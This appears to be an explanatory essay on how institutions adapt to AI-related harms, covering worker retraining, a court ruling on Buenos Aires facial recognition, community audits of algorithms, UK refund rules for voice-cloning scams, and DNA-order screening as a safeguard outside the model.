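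Some evidence from an earlier economic shock supports retraining. The US programme Trade Adjustment Assistance offers training and income support to workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compared applicants who were assigned, largely by chance, to more or less lenient officials. It found that workers accepted by the programme earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than they otherwise would have, although the yearly gain faded over time. Retraining could be less effective for workers displaced by AI if AI also changed the jobs they were retraining for.

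Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major disruption of the labour market might cause hardship and political instability that would be harder to repair than the first job losses. This is a reason to set up support before the statistics are conclusive, preferably support that expands automatically when unemployment rises and shrinks again if the danger passes.

Unions can negotiate limits on how employers use AI without waiting for legislation. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios cannot require its members to use AI and must tell them when material they are given is AI-generated. These terms apply regardless of what the models can do. However, the contract protects only writers who work under it, and it may not reduce the number who lose work.

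### What a court found in Buenos Aires

The law allowed Buenos Aires to use its facial recognition system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system in court. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, court-ordered technical examinations found in 2022 that the system had been used to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The system was then declared unconstitutional.

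A test of how accurately the software recognised faces would not have revealed this, because the harm came from whom the operators searched for. Greater accuracy could have made it worse. The examiners needed the system's records, which the organisations got access to only by going to court.

Outsiders can sometimes find technical faults too. In the Argentine province of Salta, the authorities used a system to predict which adolescents would become pregnant. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed the method from published information, without needing the developer's cooperation, and found contamination in the training data. Such contamination can make a system look more accurate than it is, so the audit cast doubt on the evidence for the system.

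In community-led audits, the people a system affects help decide what to examine. In Spain, Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors of domestic violence, to examine VioGén, software that police use to estimate a woman's risk of further attacks. Interviews with women the software had assessed could show, for example, whether they had understood the questions while in distress, which the software's records might not show. Such audits usually reach few people, and those who agree to an interview may have had worse experiences than others, so the audits are better at finding problems than at measuring how common those problems are.

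Journalists and independent incident databases can also help by making failures public so that others can look for more cases. But access and money limit all this work. Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI through 2028, with less than 0.5% of it for oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding AI projects. There is a small precedent at the Inter-American Development Bank, which adopted an ethics screening tool that Eticas had designed for projects during the pandemic. Finding out whether screening leads to better projects would require following the projects it approved and rejected.

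### Who should bear the cost

Each party to a voice-cloning scam can argue that someone else should cover the loss. The bank made a payment that its customer approved, the phone company only connected the call, and the voice-cloning company sold a tool that most people use honestly. The grandmother who lost the money knew the least about how the fraud worked.

One answer is to charge the loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. This favours charging banks, because they can delay a payment and close the account that receives it. In the UK, fraud fell enough to offset the higher refund rate, so firms' total refunds stayed about the same, but they spent more on prevention and administration. Some of those Frontier Economics consulted argued that the refund rule puts too little pressure on online platforms and telecoms companies, where much of the fraud begins. The Payment Systems Regulator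 also wants those companies to do more, and plans to publish data on which platforms scammers use.

A common objection to refunds is that they will make customers careless. The regulator reports no evidence of reckless behaviour, but only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and refunds can't make people careless if they don't know about them. The regulator will need to check again if awareness rises. For now, firms can refuse to refund customers who took too little care, unless vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

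Making AI companies pay for harm seems fair when they skip a cheap safeguard, such as a consent check. It works less well when a scammer uses free software whose maker has no money or cannot be found. Splitting the cost among several parties, as the UK does between the sending and receiving banks, gives each a reason to act, but also a reason to argue that the others should have stopped the fraud. Taxes are a more natural way to fund measures that benefit nearly everyone, such as public education or better employment statistics, since no company would recover the cost.

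### Is adaptation too slow?

The UK finalised its refund rule in December 2023 and applied it ten months later. The evaluation of the rule's first year appeared in July 2026. AI companies released several generations of models in that time. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create new difficulties faster than institutions can respond. They also point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

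The objection is strongest against defences that have to keep up with the model's abilities. Someone who learns to notice unnatural pauses in a cloned voice may be fooled when the next version removes them. Calling a relative back on a known number does not depend on how good the cloned voice is, and neither does refunding a scam victim. Such measures can remain useful for years, even if they are slow to introduce.

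Safeguards outside the model can also reduce the risk of biological weapons. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* considers people who become more dangerous by combining a model with other resources, such as sensitive biological data. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether an order includes part of a dangerous organism's DNA, whichever model the customer used. US policy requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders, but other customers can still use suppliers that don't.

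Some harms cannot be repaired, so it is too dangerous to wait for the first case and learn from it. A bank can refund a stolen deposit and improve its checks the following month, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an epidemic. When an AI system's abilities could cause irreversible harm, developers and governments have good reason to restrict access until defences exist, even if the restriction also holds back honest researchers.
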